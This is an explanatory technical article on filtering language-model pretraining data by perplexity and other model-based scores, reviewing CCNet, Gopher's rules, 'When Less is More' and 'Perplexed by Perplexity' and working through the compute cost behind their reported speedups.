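# Perplexity and model-based filtering of pretraining data, and the speedups reported for it

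## How a model scores text, and how web data was filtered before 2023

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, engineers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to each token given the tokens before it. Tokens are the units that software splits text into, usually short words or pieces of longer ones. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive held around 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes in November 2023, and that three to five billion new pages were added each month.

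Developers throw away most of a raw web crawl. It is full of menus, error messages, cookie warnings, keyword lists for search engines and machine-generated filler. Many pages are also in the wrong language. The language filter for Dolma, an English dataset, removed 61.7% of web pages. Much of the text is repeated, too. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) reported that duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a snapshot. Removing duplicates and foreign-language pages is fairly mechanical, but deciding which of the remaining documents are worth training on is harder.

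Data pruning means scoring each piece of text and using the scores to choose which part of the dataset to train on. The fraction kept is the selection rate. The scores can come from hand-written rules or from a model. If a model scores the documents, it is called the reference model, and the model trained on the remaining documents is called the final model. The goal is for the final model to reach the same performance with less training, and for the scoring to use less compute than the shorter training saves.

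### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average negative log-probability per token. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2, −3 and −1, so the average negative log-probability is 7/4 and the perplexity is 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. A model choosing among about 3.4 equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1.

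The worked example uses base 2 and the formula uses base e, but the perplexity is the same as long as the logarithm and the exponential share a base. Pruning uses only the ranking of documents by perplexity, keeping those with the lowest values (low selection), the middle ones (medium selection) or the highest (high selection). Sorting by the average negative log-probability, in any base, gives the same order.

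### Likeness and difficulty

The meaning of a low perplexity depends on the reference model's training data. If the model was trained on a curated corpus such as Wikipedia, a low perplexity indicates that a text resembles that corpus.

The standard example is CCNet, a pipeline that Wenzek and colleagues built at Facebook AI. They trained a 5-gram model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. A 5-gram model estimates the probability of a token from the four before it, using counts of the sequences in its training text. It is crude compared with a neural network, but it runs cheaply on ordinary processors. In *Rethinking KenLM*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024) scored 211 million web documents with a similar n-gram model for an estimated $1.42.

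Wenzek and colleagues used the scores to split each language into three equal parts, which they named head, middle and tail. They then trained word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent word meanings, on each part and tested them on analogy questions. Accuracy in English was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. Polish showed the same order with smaller gaps. Text more like Wikipedia was therefore more useful, at least for this modest task. Still, they didn't delete any text based on its score, because they thought some of the tail could be useful. It included valid text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums.

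Later users were less cautious. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, discarded the tail when they rebuilt the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. Doing so can remove most of the data. Their second, much larger dataset kept everything, and the tail made up 63.0 billion of its 87.5 billion English documents and about 59% of its English tokens.

Filtering for text that resembles good writing can also keep unwanted pages. Kim and colleagues found that advertisements for online roulette passed a filter trained only on good text, because advertisers tend to write politely. They added a second n-gram model, trained on spam and tweets, and counted its perplexity against the first model's. When they kept the best-scoring 30% of documents, adding the second model raised the share of pages with high educational ratings that survived from 71% to 82%. They did not train a language model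 on the filtered data, so the effect on a final model is unknown. Moore-Lewis selection had already used two models in 2010. It subtracts a document's log-probability under a general model from its log-probability under a model of the target domain, so a phrase that is common everywhere adds nothing to the document's score.

The reference model can also be trained on a sample of the same mixture that is to be pruned. Perplexity is then closer to a measure of difficulty than of resemblance to a select corpus. Low perplexity marks text that is easy to predict by the standards of the crawl, such as templates and repeated lists, but also plain prose on familiar subjects. High perplexity marks dense technical writing and rare topics, along with broken encodings and gibberish. It is therefore not obvious whether low or high perplexity marks the better text. The two readings of perplexity, as resemblance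 and as difficulty, overlap because every reference model learned from some corpus. Marion and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tried reference models of both kinds.

### What a speedup measures

To know whether pruning pays, one has to count the arithmetic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual approximation. Running a token through a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, takes about two operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much again. Hence:

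training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

scoring compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Scoring a token takes a third of the compute of training on it with a model of the same size, but the reference model has to process every candidate document, including those later discarded. If the final model trains on each remaining token once, the ratio of scoring compute to training compute is the reference model's size divided by the final model's size, divided again by three times the fraction of tokens kept. For example, suppose a reference model with 100 million parameters scores 40 billion tokens, and a final model with 1 billion parameters trains on half of them. Scoring takes 8 × 10¹⁸ operations and training takes 1.2 × 10²⁰, so the overhead is just under 7%. It would be 67% if the reference model were as large as the final one. Training the reference model takes additional compute, unless a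 suitable one already exists.

The 20 billion training tokens in that example follow a ratio from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. They found that both should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. Training at about this ratio is therefore known as Chinchilla-optimal. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it close to optimal on the Pile dataset too. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter, because a small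 model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

One of the two main ways researchers report savings is the step speedup, which is the number of training steps the baseline takes to reach a given score divided by the number the pruned run takes to reach the same score. A step is one update of the parameters on one batch of text. A step speedup of 1.45× means the pruned run takes 1/1.45, or 69%, of the baseline's steps, which is 31% fewer. With model size and batch size fixed, training compute is proportional to steps, so it also falls by 31%. That figure excludes the compute used to score the text.

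The compute multiplier is the number of times more training compute one dataset needs than another to reach the same performance. It can compare runs with different model sizes as well as different lengths. This matters because the step at which a pruned run overtakes a finished baseline can slightly understate the gain from pruning. Hoffmann and colleagues found that an intermediate checkpoint has a higher loss (a worse average prediction) than a model whose learning-rate schedule was set to finish at that point.

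Reported savings in steps or data can easily mislead if the baseline is unsuitable, as an early claim for perplexity sampling shows. *BERTIN* (de la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues, 2022) reported pretraining a Spanish model in about half the usual steps with a fifth of the data. The team scored Spanish web pages with a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia and sampled about 50 million of 416 million documents. They favoured the middle of the perplexity range because they took very low values to indicate short, repetitive text and very high values to indicate poor text. The "usual" number of steps came from the published schedule of RoBERTa, the English model whose recipe they followed, and they had fixed their shorter schedule in advance.

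De la Rosa and colleagues also trained on a random sample of the same size for the same number of steps. At a sequence length of 128 tokens, the better of their two perplexity-based samples gave 66.08% accuracy at filling in masked words, against 65.20% for the random sample. At length 512, the gap was larger, at 68.73% against 59.07%. However, the random run kept its old optimizer state when they switched to longer sequences, while the other runs started with a fresh one, and they suspect that this caused the drop. This leaves a small gain in accuracy at equal steps, with no measured reduction in the number of training steps needed.

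### Gopher's hand-written rules

The other model-based score in use before 2023 came from quality classifiers, which are models trained to tell chosen "good" examples from ordinary web text. OpenAI built one for GPT-3 in 2020. According to Albalak and colleagues, its good examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText (a collection of pages linked from Reddit), and OpenAI kept some low-scoring documents at random to preserve variety. Meta later relied on classifiers for Llama 3 too, but DeepMind deliberately avoided them.

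*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes MassiveText, the dataset used to train Gopher. It contains 2.35 billion documents of web text, books, news and code, about 10.5 terabytes. Its curated web portion, MassiveWeb, supplied 48% of the training text. Only MassiveWeb went through the quality and repetition filters, which consist entirely of rules that a person can read and check, and each document had to pass all of them.

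| Property of the document | Limit |
|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Average word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash signs per word, and ellipses per word | at most 0.1 each |
| Lines that begin with a bullet point | at most 90% |
| Lines that end with an ellipsis | at most 30% |
| Words with at least one letter | at least 80% |
| Different words from the list *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | at least 2 |
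| Duplicate lines, and duplicate paragraphs | at most 30% each |
| Characters inside duplicate lines, and inside duplicate paragraphs | at most 20% each |
| Characters inside the most frequent two-word sequence | at most 20% |
| Characters inside repeated five-word sequences | at most 15% |
| Characters inside repeated ten-word sequences | at most 10% |

After these filters, the pipeline deduplicated the data. When two documents shared too many 13-word sequences (a similarity above 0.8), it removed one of them at random.

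Rae and colleagues considered ranking documents by their likelihood under an existing model, which is perplexity filtering, but gave three reasons for not relying on it. First, text with a high likelihood is not necessarily good, even when the model learned from good text. For example, a capable model predicts the third copy of a repeated sentence almost perfectly. Second, calculating likelihoods for so many documents can take a lot of compute. Third, the method carries a greater risk of unintended bias. They still called it an interesting area for future work.

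The point about repetition is sound, but it applies mainly to keeping the documents with the lowest perplexity. It applies much less to keeping those with medium perplexity, or to scoring documents that have already passed a repetition filter. Compute is a serious concern for a large neural reference model but hardly one for an n-gram model. There is some direct evidence of bias, though it concerns classifiers. Albalak and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Gururangan and colleagues, who rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Rae and colleagues had similarly feared that a filter built on a "gold" set of text would erase dialects.

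Rae and colleagues tested their pipeline by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on the output of each stage. The quality rules greatly lowered the loss on all three test sets, and deduplication lowered it substantially further. The finished MassiveWeb also beat two existing datasets, C4 and OpenWebText, on all three. The tests were small, with each dataset cut to 5 gigabytes of text (roughly 1.2 billion tokens), or less than one distinct token per parameter. The researchers did not include a likelihood-ranked dataset in the comparison or measure how much training the rules saved.

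Weber and colleagues tested the Gopher rules again at a larger scale for RedPajama-V2, a collection of over 100 trillion tokens of web text with quality measurements for its documents. They trained models with 468 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each and averaged their accuracy over a set of benchmarks. On a single 2023 crawl, unfiltered text gave 36.4%, while the full Gopher rules combined with near-duplicate removal gave 37.6%, the best result for any version of that dataset. No run on this crawl removed near-duplicates alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the Gopher rules. In a cleaner comparison on nine crawls, adding the Gopher rules to near-duplicate removal and the C4 rules raised the average from 35.3% to 36.7%. Weber and colleagues also concluded that Gopher's natural-language rules work better than its repetition rules, but the natural-language rules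 had a slightly lower average, 37.2% compared with 37.5%.

The same runs make it harder to judge models by loss alone. On the single crawl, the model trained on filtered text did better on the benchmarks but worse at predicting varied text, with a perplexity of 24.9 on the Pile, against 19.7 for the model trained on unfiltered text. Weber and colleagues think the breadth of such test sets is at least part of the reason, since filtering leaves a model less prepared for the kinds of text it removes.

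## 2023: perplexity compared with costlier scores

Rae and colleagues had left likelihood ranking for future work. In 2023, Max Marion and colleagues at Cohere, a company that builds language models, tested it systematically. Their paper, *When Less is More*, compares pruning by perplexity with random pruning and pruning by two more elaborate scores.

The researchers started with 7.6 billion tokens from the May 2022 snapshot of Common Crawl. Filters had already removed repetitive, toxic and symbol-heavy documents, so the experiments measure what a model-based score adds to such filtering. They joined the documents end to end and cut the text into sequences of 2,048 tokens, the length their models process at once, so a sequence can contain the end of one document and the start of another. They scored each sequence separately.

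They then kept 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the sequences, from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking. The middle 30% runs from the 35th percentile to the 65th. They trained a new final model on each subset, usually with 124 million parameters and occasionally with 1.5 billion. The reference models had between 124 million and 52 billion parameters. The large ones were Cohere's own language models, trained on far bigger web datasets.

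The main measure was perplexity on 266 million held-out tokens from the same snapshot, which were prefiltered in the same way but not pruned. To check whether ranking the data by a score helped, the researchers also pruned at random as a control, keeping the same fractions of the data.

### EL2N and memorization

EL2N, short for "error L2-norm", comes from image classification, where a model gives a probability to each possible label. The score measures how far those probabilities are from the right answer. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, calculated it a few passes into training and averaged it over ten training runs. Discarding the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, then slightly improved test accuracy.

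For text, the "label" is the next token. For a sequence of t tokens:

EL2N = (1/t) × Σ ‖ŷᵢ − yᵢ‖₂

Here ŷᵢ is the list of probabilities that the reference model gives to every token in its vocabulary, and yᵢ is a list with 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. Suppose the model gives the three tokens in its vocabulary probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first one is correct. The errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score for that position is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.37. If the model had put the remaining 0.3 on one wrong token, the score would be about 0.42. Perplexity would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. EL2N is also at most √2 per token, so a single very improbable token can't dominate a sequence's score as it can with perplexity.

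The memorization score measures how much of a text a model can reproduce. Marion and colleagues gave the reference model the first 32 tokens of a sequence, had it generate the next 32 by always choosing the most likely token, and counted the fraction that matched the original. A score of 1 means verbatim recall. The score uses only the first 64 of a sequence's 2,048 tokens. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, had used it to forecast which passages a large model would memorize, since these might include personal information. Marion and colleagues guessed that a model might still have something to learn from poorly memorized text.

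### Which text to keep

The best results came from using the 52-billion-parameter reference model and keeping text from the middle of the perplexity ranking. Keeping the middle 50% lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with no pruning, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Perplexity pruning beat random pruning at every selection rate. EL2N pruning worked best when it kept the middle of its ranking, and memorization pruning when it kept the least memorized text, but both did only about as well as random pruning, and neither beat the unpruned dataset.

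Low selection, which keeps the text that is easiest to predict, did worst, and its results got worse as the reference model got larger. The samples printed in *When Less is More* may explain why. The low end of the 52-billion-parameter model's ranking includes terms-of-service boilerplate, such as clauses in which users grant a website a license to their posts. A strong model predicts such text very well, and a new model probably learns little from training on more of it.

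The reference model's training data also mattered. Marion and colleagues trained one 124-million-parameter reference model on Wikipedia and another on Common Crawl. Both gave their best results when used to keep the middle 70% of the text ranked by perplexity, and the Wikipedia version did 0.69% better. The text closest to Wikipedia was not the best choice here, whereas CCNet's head, the third of its text most like Wikipedia, had produced the best word embeddings.

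A reference model can produce useful scores before it finishes training. After 250 steps, or training on the equivalent of 14% of the dataset, its scores barely distinguished good subsets from bad ones. After 1,000 steps, or 55%, they worked about as well as those of a fully trained model of the same size.

The size of the reference model made a larger difference. The best final model trained on data pruned with the 52-billion-parameter reference model had a test perplexity 2.2% lower than the best one using a 124-million-parameter reference model. This weakens the paper's main conclusion, that perplexity outperforms the more elaborate scores, because the EL2N and memorization scores came from 124-million-parameter models. At a selection rate of 50%, the best perplexity run beat EL2N by 1.33% and memorization by 1.77%, both less than the 2.2% difference between reference models. With reference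 models of equal size, perplexity may well have come last. The figures also imply that pruning with the small reference model left the final model more than 1% worse than no pruning.

### Larger final models and GLUE

At 1.5 billion parameters, medium selection with the largest reference model improved test perplexity by 1.5% over no pruning and again beat random pruning at every rate. Random pruning also beat no pruning at this size, which is strange because a random subset contains nothing that the full dataset lacks. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain this, in which case some of the 1.5% improvement may also be due to chance.

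Marion and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the models, training them further on six tasks from the language-understanding benchmark GLUE. The table gives accuracy in percent. For each pruning method it shows the best result from the four selection rates, which favors pruning because the unpruned model had only one result.

| Task | No pruning | Random | Memorization | EL2N | Perplexity (52B) |
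|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 78.15 | 78.19 | 78.52 | 79.17 | 78.40 |
| MRPC | 64.32 | 66.04 | 65.89 | 66.46 | 65.36 |
| QQP | 76.55 | 76.58 | 76.51 | 77.47 | 76.82 |
| QNLI | 65.40 | 65.44 | 66.03 | 68.63 | 66.74 |
| RTE | 49.69 | 51.33 | 50.39 | 51.95 | 51.17 |
| WNLI | 51.56 | 50.62 | 54.38 | 55.31 | 53.44 |

EL2N has the highest score on all six tasks. In its text, *When Less is More* instead reports that memorization did best on SST2 and WNLI and perplexity did best on QQP and QNLI, which is true only if the EL2N rows are excluded. Still, the table is weak evidence for EL2N. RTE and WNLI have two possible answers, and every model scores close to the 50% expected from guessing. On WNLI, repeated fine-tuning of the same model typically gave scores that varied by several points. The table does undercut the idea that a 1% gain in test perplexity carries over to these tasks, because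 the method with the best perplexity was not the best on any of them.

### Later tests and limits

Other researchers have since confirmed that selecting the lowest-perplexity text is harmful. *QuRating* (2024) used a 2.7-billion-parameter reference model to choose 30 billion tokens from a corpus of 260 billion, and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on them for a single pass. Average accuracy on ten tasks was 44.9% with random selection, 41.7% with the lowest-perplexity text and 43.5% with the highest. *DataMan* (2025) reports the same ranking by test perplexity: 10.75 with random selection, 16.04 with the lowest-perplexity text and 11.34 with the highest. Neither comparison included medium-perplexity text, which Marion and colleagues had found best.

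That leaves a gain of about 1% on one snapshot of one web source. The prefiltering may partly explain why the gain is so small. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tried perplexity filtering on noisy and clean datasets and found that filtering helps mainly with the noisy ones. The measure used, test perplexity on unpruned web text, is also narrow, as Weber and colleagues' results on the Pile illustrate.

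Marion and colleagues originally concluded that developers could remove "the majority of pretraining data" without losing performance. The abstract of *When Less is More* in the NeurIPS listing uses "large amounts" instead, and it no longer describes the other scores as requiring more computation.

### A saving in data, not in compute

All the 124-million-parameter models trained for 8,000 steps, or about 33 billion tokens, regardless of dataset size. That meant 4.4 passes over the full dataset, about nine over a subset half its size, and about 15 over a 30% subset. Each run therefore used the same training compute, 6 × 124 million × 33 billion, or roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pruning reduced the number of distinct tokens the final model needed, but not the length of its training. It also didn't reduce the amount of text the researchers had to collect, because the reference model had to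 process all of it.

Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) used the same design in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*. They trained every model on 524 billion tokens, regardless of the size of its subset of the C4 dataset, to avoid penalizing methods that keep a small amount of good text. They also note that if a model reads each token only once, using less data shortens training proportionally.

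Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes fades quickly beyond about 16. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) fits a formula for the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones: 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24. The small models in Marion's experiments trained on about 270 tokens per parameter, which gives roughly ten passes. A model trained for 15 passes, well beyond that point, still beat the baseline without pruning by 0.80%, so the ranking may help more than that comparison suggests. Random pruning is a fairer comparison because both models repeat their text equally often.

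Marion and colleagues did not report a step speedup, so there is no direct figure for the compute saved by the 1% improvement. They chose 8,000 steps because performance had levelled off by then. When the curve is that flat, even a small improvement can take many more steps to reach, so the saving could be considerable.

### The cost of a 52-billion-parameter reference model

No speedup could have repaid the scoring within a single one of these runs, however. For a 52-billion-parameter model to read 7.6 billion tokens takes 2 × 52 billion × 7.6 billion operations, or about 8 × 10²⁰. That is some 30 times the compute for training one 124-million-parameter final model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter final model that trains on 7.6 billion tokens, the ratio is still about 12. (The paper's step count and batch size imply twice as many training tokens at that size, which would bring the ratio down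 to about six.)

It also means that perplexity did not take the least compute in these experiments. The best EL2N score came from one small model after 1,000 training steps. Training that model and scoring the dataset with it took about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a hundredth of what the 52-billion-parameter model used for scoring alone. Perplexity is simpler to obtain, however, because any existing language model can provide it. Averaging EL2N over ten models requires training ten models, and the memorization score requires a reference model that has already trained on the text.

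Cohere already had its large model, so it didn't have to train one. Reusing the scores across training runs would also help, but not enough for models as small as 124 million parameters. If pruning saved a quarter of the compute in each run at that size, about 130 runs would have to share the scores to break even.

Scoring is much easier to justify when the final model is larger than the reference model. Suppose the same 52-billion-parameter model ranks the data for a 500-billion-parameter final model, which then trains on the better half once. Scoring adds about 7% to the training compute, which a step speedup of 1.07× is enough to offset.

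In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) tested when perplexity selection is worth its compute in fine-tuning. They used a 7-billion-parameter reference model to select training examples and counted its compute as part of the budget. When the final model had 7 or 13 billion parameters, methods that need little compute, such as word matching, gave better results for the same total compute. At 70 billion parameters, perplexity selection did better. From their fitted curves, they estimate that perplexity selection becomes worthwhile once the final model is about five times the size of the reference model. That threshold may not apply to pretraining, but the final models in Marion's best experiments were between 35 and 420 times smaller than the reference model.

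Even when selection reduces total compute, the saving in compute is smaller than the saving in data. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports both savings for an already pretrained 1.1-billion-parameter model. Further training on 1 billion selected tokens beat training on 10 billion tokens without selection. This is a tenfold saving in tokens, but only a 3.9-fold saving in GPU-hours when those spent on selection are included.

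Another way to limit compute is to run large models on only a sample of the text. In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran six Llama models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 900,000 documents. They then used the scores to train a fastText classifier, a small program that needs little compute, and filtered the rest of the data with it.

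## 2024: small reference models and the 1.45× speedup

The simplest way to reduce the compute needed for scoring is to use a smaller reference model. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) used one with 125 million parameters, about 400 times smaller than the largest in Marion's experiments. It reported that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data needed up to 1.45 times fewer training steps to match the baseline. The team included Max Marion, and most of its members worked at the data and AI company Databricks. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

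### The algorithm

The method has five steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into two parts, one for the reference model and one for the final model.
2. Train the reference model on its part. Ankner and colleagues used 26 billion tokens.
3. Calculate the reference model's perplexity on every text in the other part.
4. Rank those texts and keep a band of percentiles. At a selection rate of 50%, low selection keeps percentiles 0 to 50, medium selection 25 to 75, and high selection 50 to 100.
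5. Train the final model from scratch on the remaining texts.

Because the split is random, the reference model trains on the same mixture it scores, so its perplexity mainly measures how difficult the text is. The split also keeps the model from scoring its own training text, which would have misleadingly low perplexity.

Ankner and colleagues trained final models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters on a Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. They used two datasets that others had already filtered with basic rules. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, code and legal text, and only 15.61% of it comes from general web scrapes. Dolma has seven sources, and 81.31% of it comes from Common Crawl. In the main experiments, enough text remained after pruning to train without repetition, so the unpruned baseline amounts to random selection.

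They tested the models on 33 question-answering tasks in five categories, and rescaled each accuracy so that guessing scores zero:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, 40% on a four-choice test becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. The overall score is the average of the five category averages. They ran each experiment twice.

### Gains and step speedups

Every pruned model in the main comparison beat its baseline. The scores below are in percentage points above chance, on the rescaled measure.

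| Dataset and final model | Selection | No pruning | Pruned | Gain | Step speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1B | high, 50% | 13.73 | 15.62 | 1.89 | 1.31× |
| Pile, 3B | high, 50% | 18.63 | 20.67 | 2.04 | 1.45× |
| Dolma, 1B | medium, 50% | 13.84 | 15.35 | 1.51 | 1.29× |
| Dolma, 3B | medium, 50% | 19.20 | 19.79 | 0.59 | 1.14× |

The 1.45× speedup is the highest of four. In an earlier workshop version, Ankner et al. (2024) reported a 1.36× speedup and a gain of 1.35 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

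Ankner and colleagues measured the speedups by testing partly trained checkpoints to find when the pruned run matched the baseline's score. The pruned models were ahead at every checkpoint, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on one lucky measurement. The size of the speedup is less certain because accuracy rises slowly late in training, when a small error in a score can shift the matching point by many steps. However, reading the pruned run's score from an intermediate checkpoint slightly understates the gain.

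The settings came from a search on the 1-billion-parameter models that used scores on the same 33 tasks, which tends to inflate the results at that size. The 3-billion-parameter models used the same settings without a new search, so they are a fairer test. For these larger models, the gain held up on the Pile but shrank by more than half on Dolma.

### The net speedup

The four speedups exclude the compute used for the reference model. The paper gives no total that includes it, but its settings allow an estimate, at 6 operations per parameter per token for training and 2 for scoring.

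Ankner and colleagues describe 130 billion tokens as five times Chinchilla-optimal for their smaller final model. This implies 26 billion tokens for the normal run and about 1.3 billion parameters. For the larger one, assume 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens. At a selection rate of 50%, the reference model must score two tokens for every token that the final model trains on. Assume also that scoring stops once there is enough text for the shortened run. Then:

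net speedup = baseline training / (pruned training + reference training + scoring)

The table gives compute in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

| Run | Baseline training | Pruned training | Reference training | Scoring | Step speedup | Net speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1B | 203 | 155 | 19.5 | 9.9 | 1.31× | 1.10× |
| Pile, 3B | 1,080 | 745 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 1.45× | 1.38× |
| Dolma, 1B | 203 | 157 | 19.5 | 10.1 | 1.29× | 1.09× |
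| Dolma, 3B | 1,080 | 947 | 19.5 | 26.3 | 1.14× | 1.09× |

For the 1-billion-parameter models, the reference model uses up more than 60% of the compute that pruning saves. At 3 billion parameters, it uses up about 12% of the saving on the Pile and 35% on Dolma. Training the reference model takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the final model, so this part of the overhead matters less as the final model grows.

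The reference model may have been trained for longer than necessary. It trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. If a tenth of that training gave equally good scores, the net speedup for the smaller Pile model would be 1.22× instead of 1.10×. Ankner and colleagues did not test this, though Marion and colleagues had got useful scores from a partly trained reference model.

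In *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that selection and training should share one compute budget, because the compute used for selection could instead train the baseline for longer. One of their examples is D4, a 2023 method that removes near-duplicate documents and diversifies the rest. It reached the baseline's perplexity in about 20% fewer steps, which saved roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. Comparing the documents took 888 GPU-hours, so the net saving was about 3,400. Another example is MATES, which updates its choice of text as training proceeds. Selection's share of total compute fell from 21.7% for a model with 410 million parameters to 11.5% for one with 1 billion.

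### The cost of finding the settings

The net figures still assume that the best way to select texts is already known. For each dataset, Ankner and colleagues first compared low, medium and high selection at a rate of 50%, then tried the best of them at 25% and 75%. Running two trials for each of these five settings means training the smaller final model ten times, which takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, nearly twice the compute of one 3-billion-parameter baseline run. One trial per setting would halve this total but give noisier results.

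At the net savings in the table, it would take about seven 3-billion-parameter runs on the Pile, or about 23 on Dolma, to save as much compute as the search used. A single Chinchilla-optimal run could also save that much if the model had about 7.5 billion parameters and the step speedup stayed at 1.45×, or about 12 billion parameters at 1.14×. Ankner and colleagues suggest that developers can find good settings with little compute because those from the smaller model also worked for the larger one. That is plausible for models far above these sizes, but they tested only one step up, from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters.

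### Which texts to keep depends on the dataset

The search showed that a good choice for one dataset can be a poor one for the other. These are the average scores of the 1-billion-parameter models at a selection rate of 50%:

| Dataset | No pruning | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | 13.73 | 9.56 | 13.50 | 15.62 |
| Dolma | 13.84 | 12.96 | 15.35 | 14.52 |

Medium selection, the best choice on Dolma, slightly hurt performance on the Pile. Low selection hurt performance on both, as in Marion's experiments. The selection rate mattered less. On the Pile, keeping 25% of the data gave a score of 15.74, about the same as keeping 50%, while keeping 75% gave 14.28. On Dolma, keeping 25% or 75% gave about 14.8. Keeping 25% instead of 50% also doubles the scoring compute for each token kept.

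The mix of sources probably explains much of the difference between the datasets, because ranking the Pile by perplexity partly sorts it by source. High selection nearly doubled the shares of the Pile's two main web sources, Pile-CC and OpenWebText2, and cut the shares of code from GitHub and papers from arXiv and PubMed Central by at least a factor of three. Despite being technical, code and papers tend to have low perplexity because they follow rigid conventions and the reference model had trained on plenty of both.

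A simpler change, such as taking more web text and less code, might therefore produce much of the gain on the Pile. Ankner and colleagues did not compare the pruned data with a random sample that had the same mix of sources. Dolma was already mostly web text, and pruning shifted its mix in the same direction but less sharply. The gain on Dolma was smaller, but it is better evidence that perplexity can pick out useful documents within a source.

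Removing code and papers may weaken symbolic problem solving, a category that includes arithmetic, algorithms and logic puzzles. In the 3-billion-parameter models, the score for this category fell from 4.88 to 2.91 on the Pile and from 4.40 to 3.30 on Dolma. The scores are close to chance, so the differences could be noise, but all four pruned models did worse than their baselines in this category. The Pile model's gains came mostly from world knowledge (21.82 to 25.80), language understanding (39.08 to 43.32) and common sense (13.09 to 16.24). The same pruned dataset might therefore suit a general chatbot but not a coding model.

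### Longer training and repeated text

Ankner and colleagues expected better data to help more in longer training. To test this, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 130 billion tokens, five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The gain from filtering was 1.74 points on the Pile, close to the 1.89 of the shorter run, but on Dolma it fell from 1.51 to 0.84. Developers now often train small models for far longer than this, and given the Dolma result, it is unclear whether the gain would persist.

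They also limited the available text, so that a Chinchilla-optimal run needed between half a pass and eight passes over the unpruned data. Pruning to 50% doubles the number of passes. The pruned models kept their advantage only up to two passes over the raw data, or four over the pruned data. This matches the limit of about four passes that Muennighoff and colleagues had found for ordinary text, so pruning did not increase the number of times text could usefully be repeated.

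### Test perplexity as a misleading measure

Ankner's pruning raised the 1-billion-parameter model's average task score but worsened its test perplexity, the measure that Marion and colleagues used. On the Pile, the task score rose from 13.73 to 15.62, while perplexity on held-out text rose from 7.83 to 8.51, about 9% worse. On Dolma, the task score rose from 13.84 to 15.35 and test perplexity rose from 13.53 to 14.33.

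Ankner and colleagues argue, much as Weber and colleagues did for their results on the Pile, that testing a model on the original mix of text is unfair if it trained on a different mix. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) points out the more general problem that perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its correctness, so the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

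The two teams' different measures explain much of their disagreement about small reference models. Marion and colleagues used test perplexity when they found that a much larger reference model chose better text. Ankner's small reference model would also have looked poor on that measure, yet it improved task scores. But the experiments differed in other ways too. Marion's final models were mostly much smaller and were trained on the same data many times. No one has run both sizes of reference model on Ankner's tasks, so a larger one might still choose better text.

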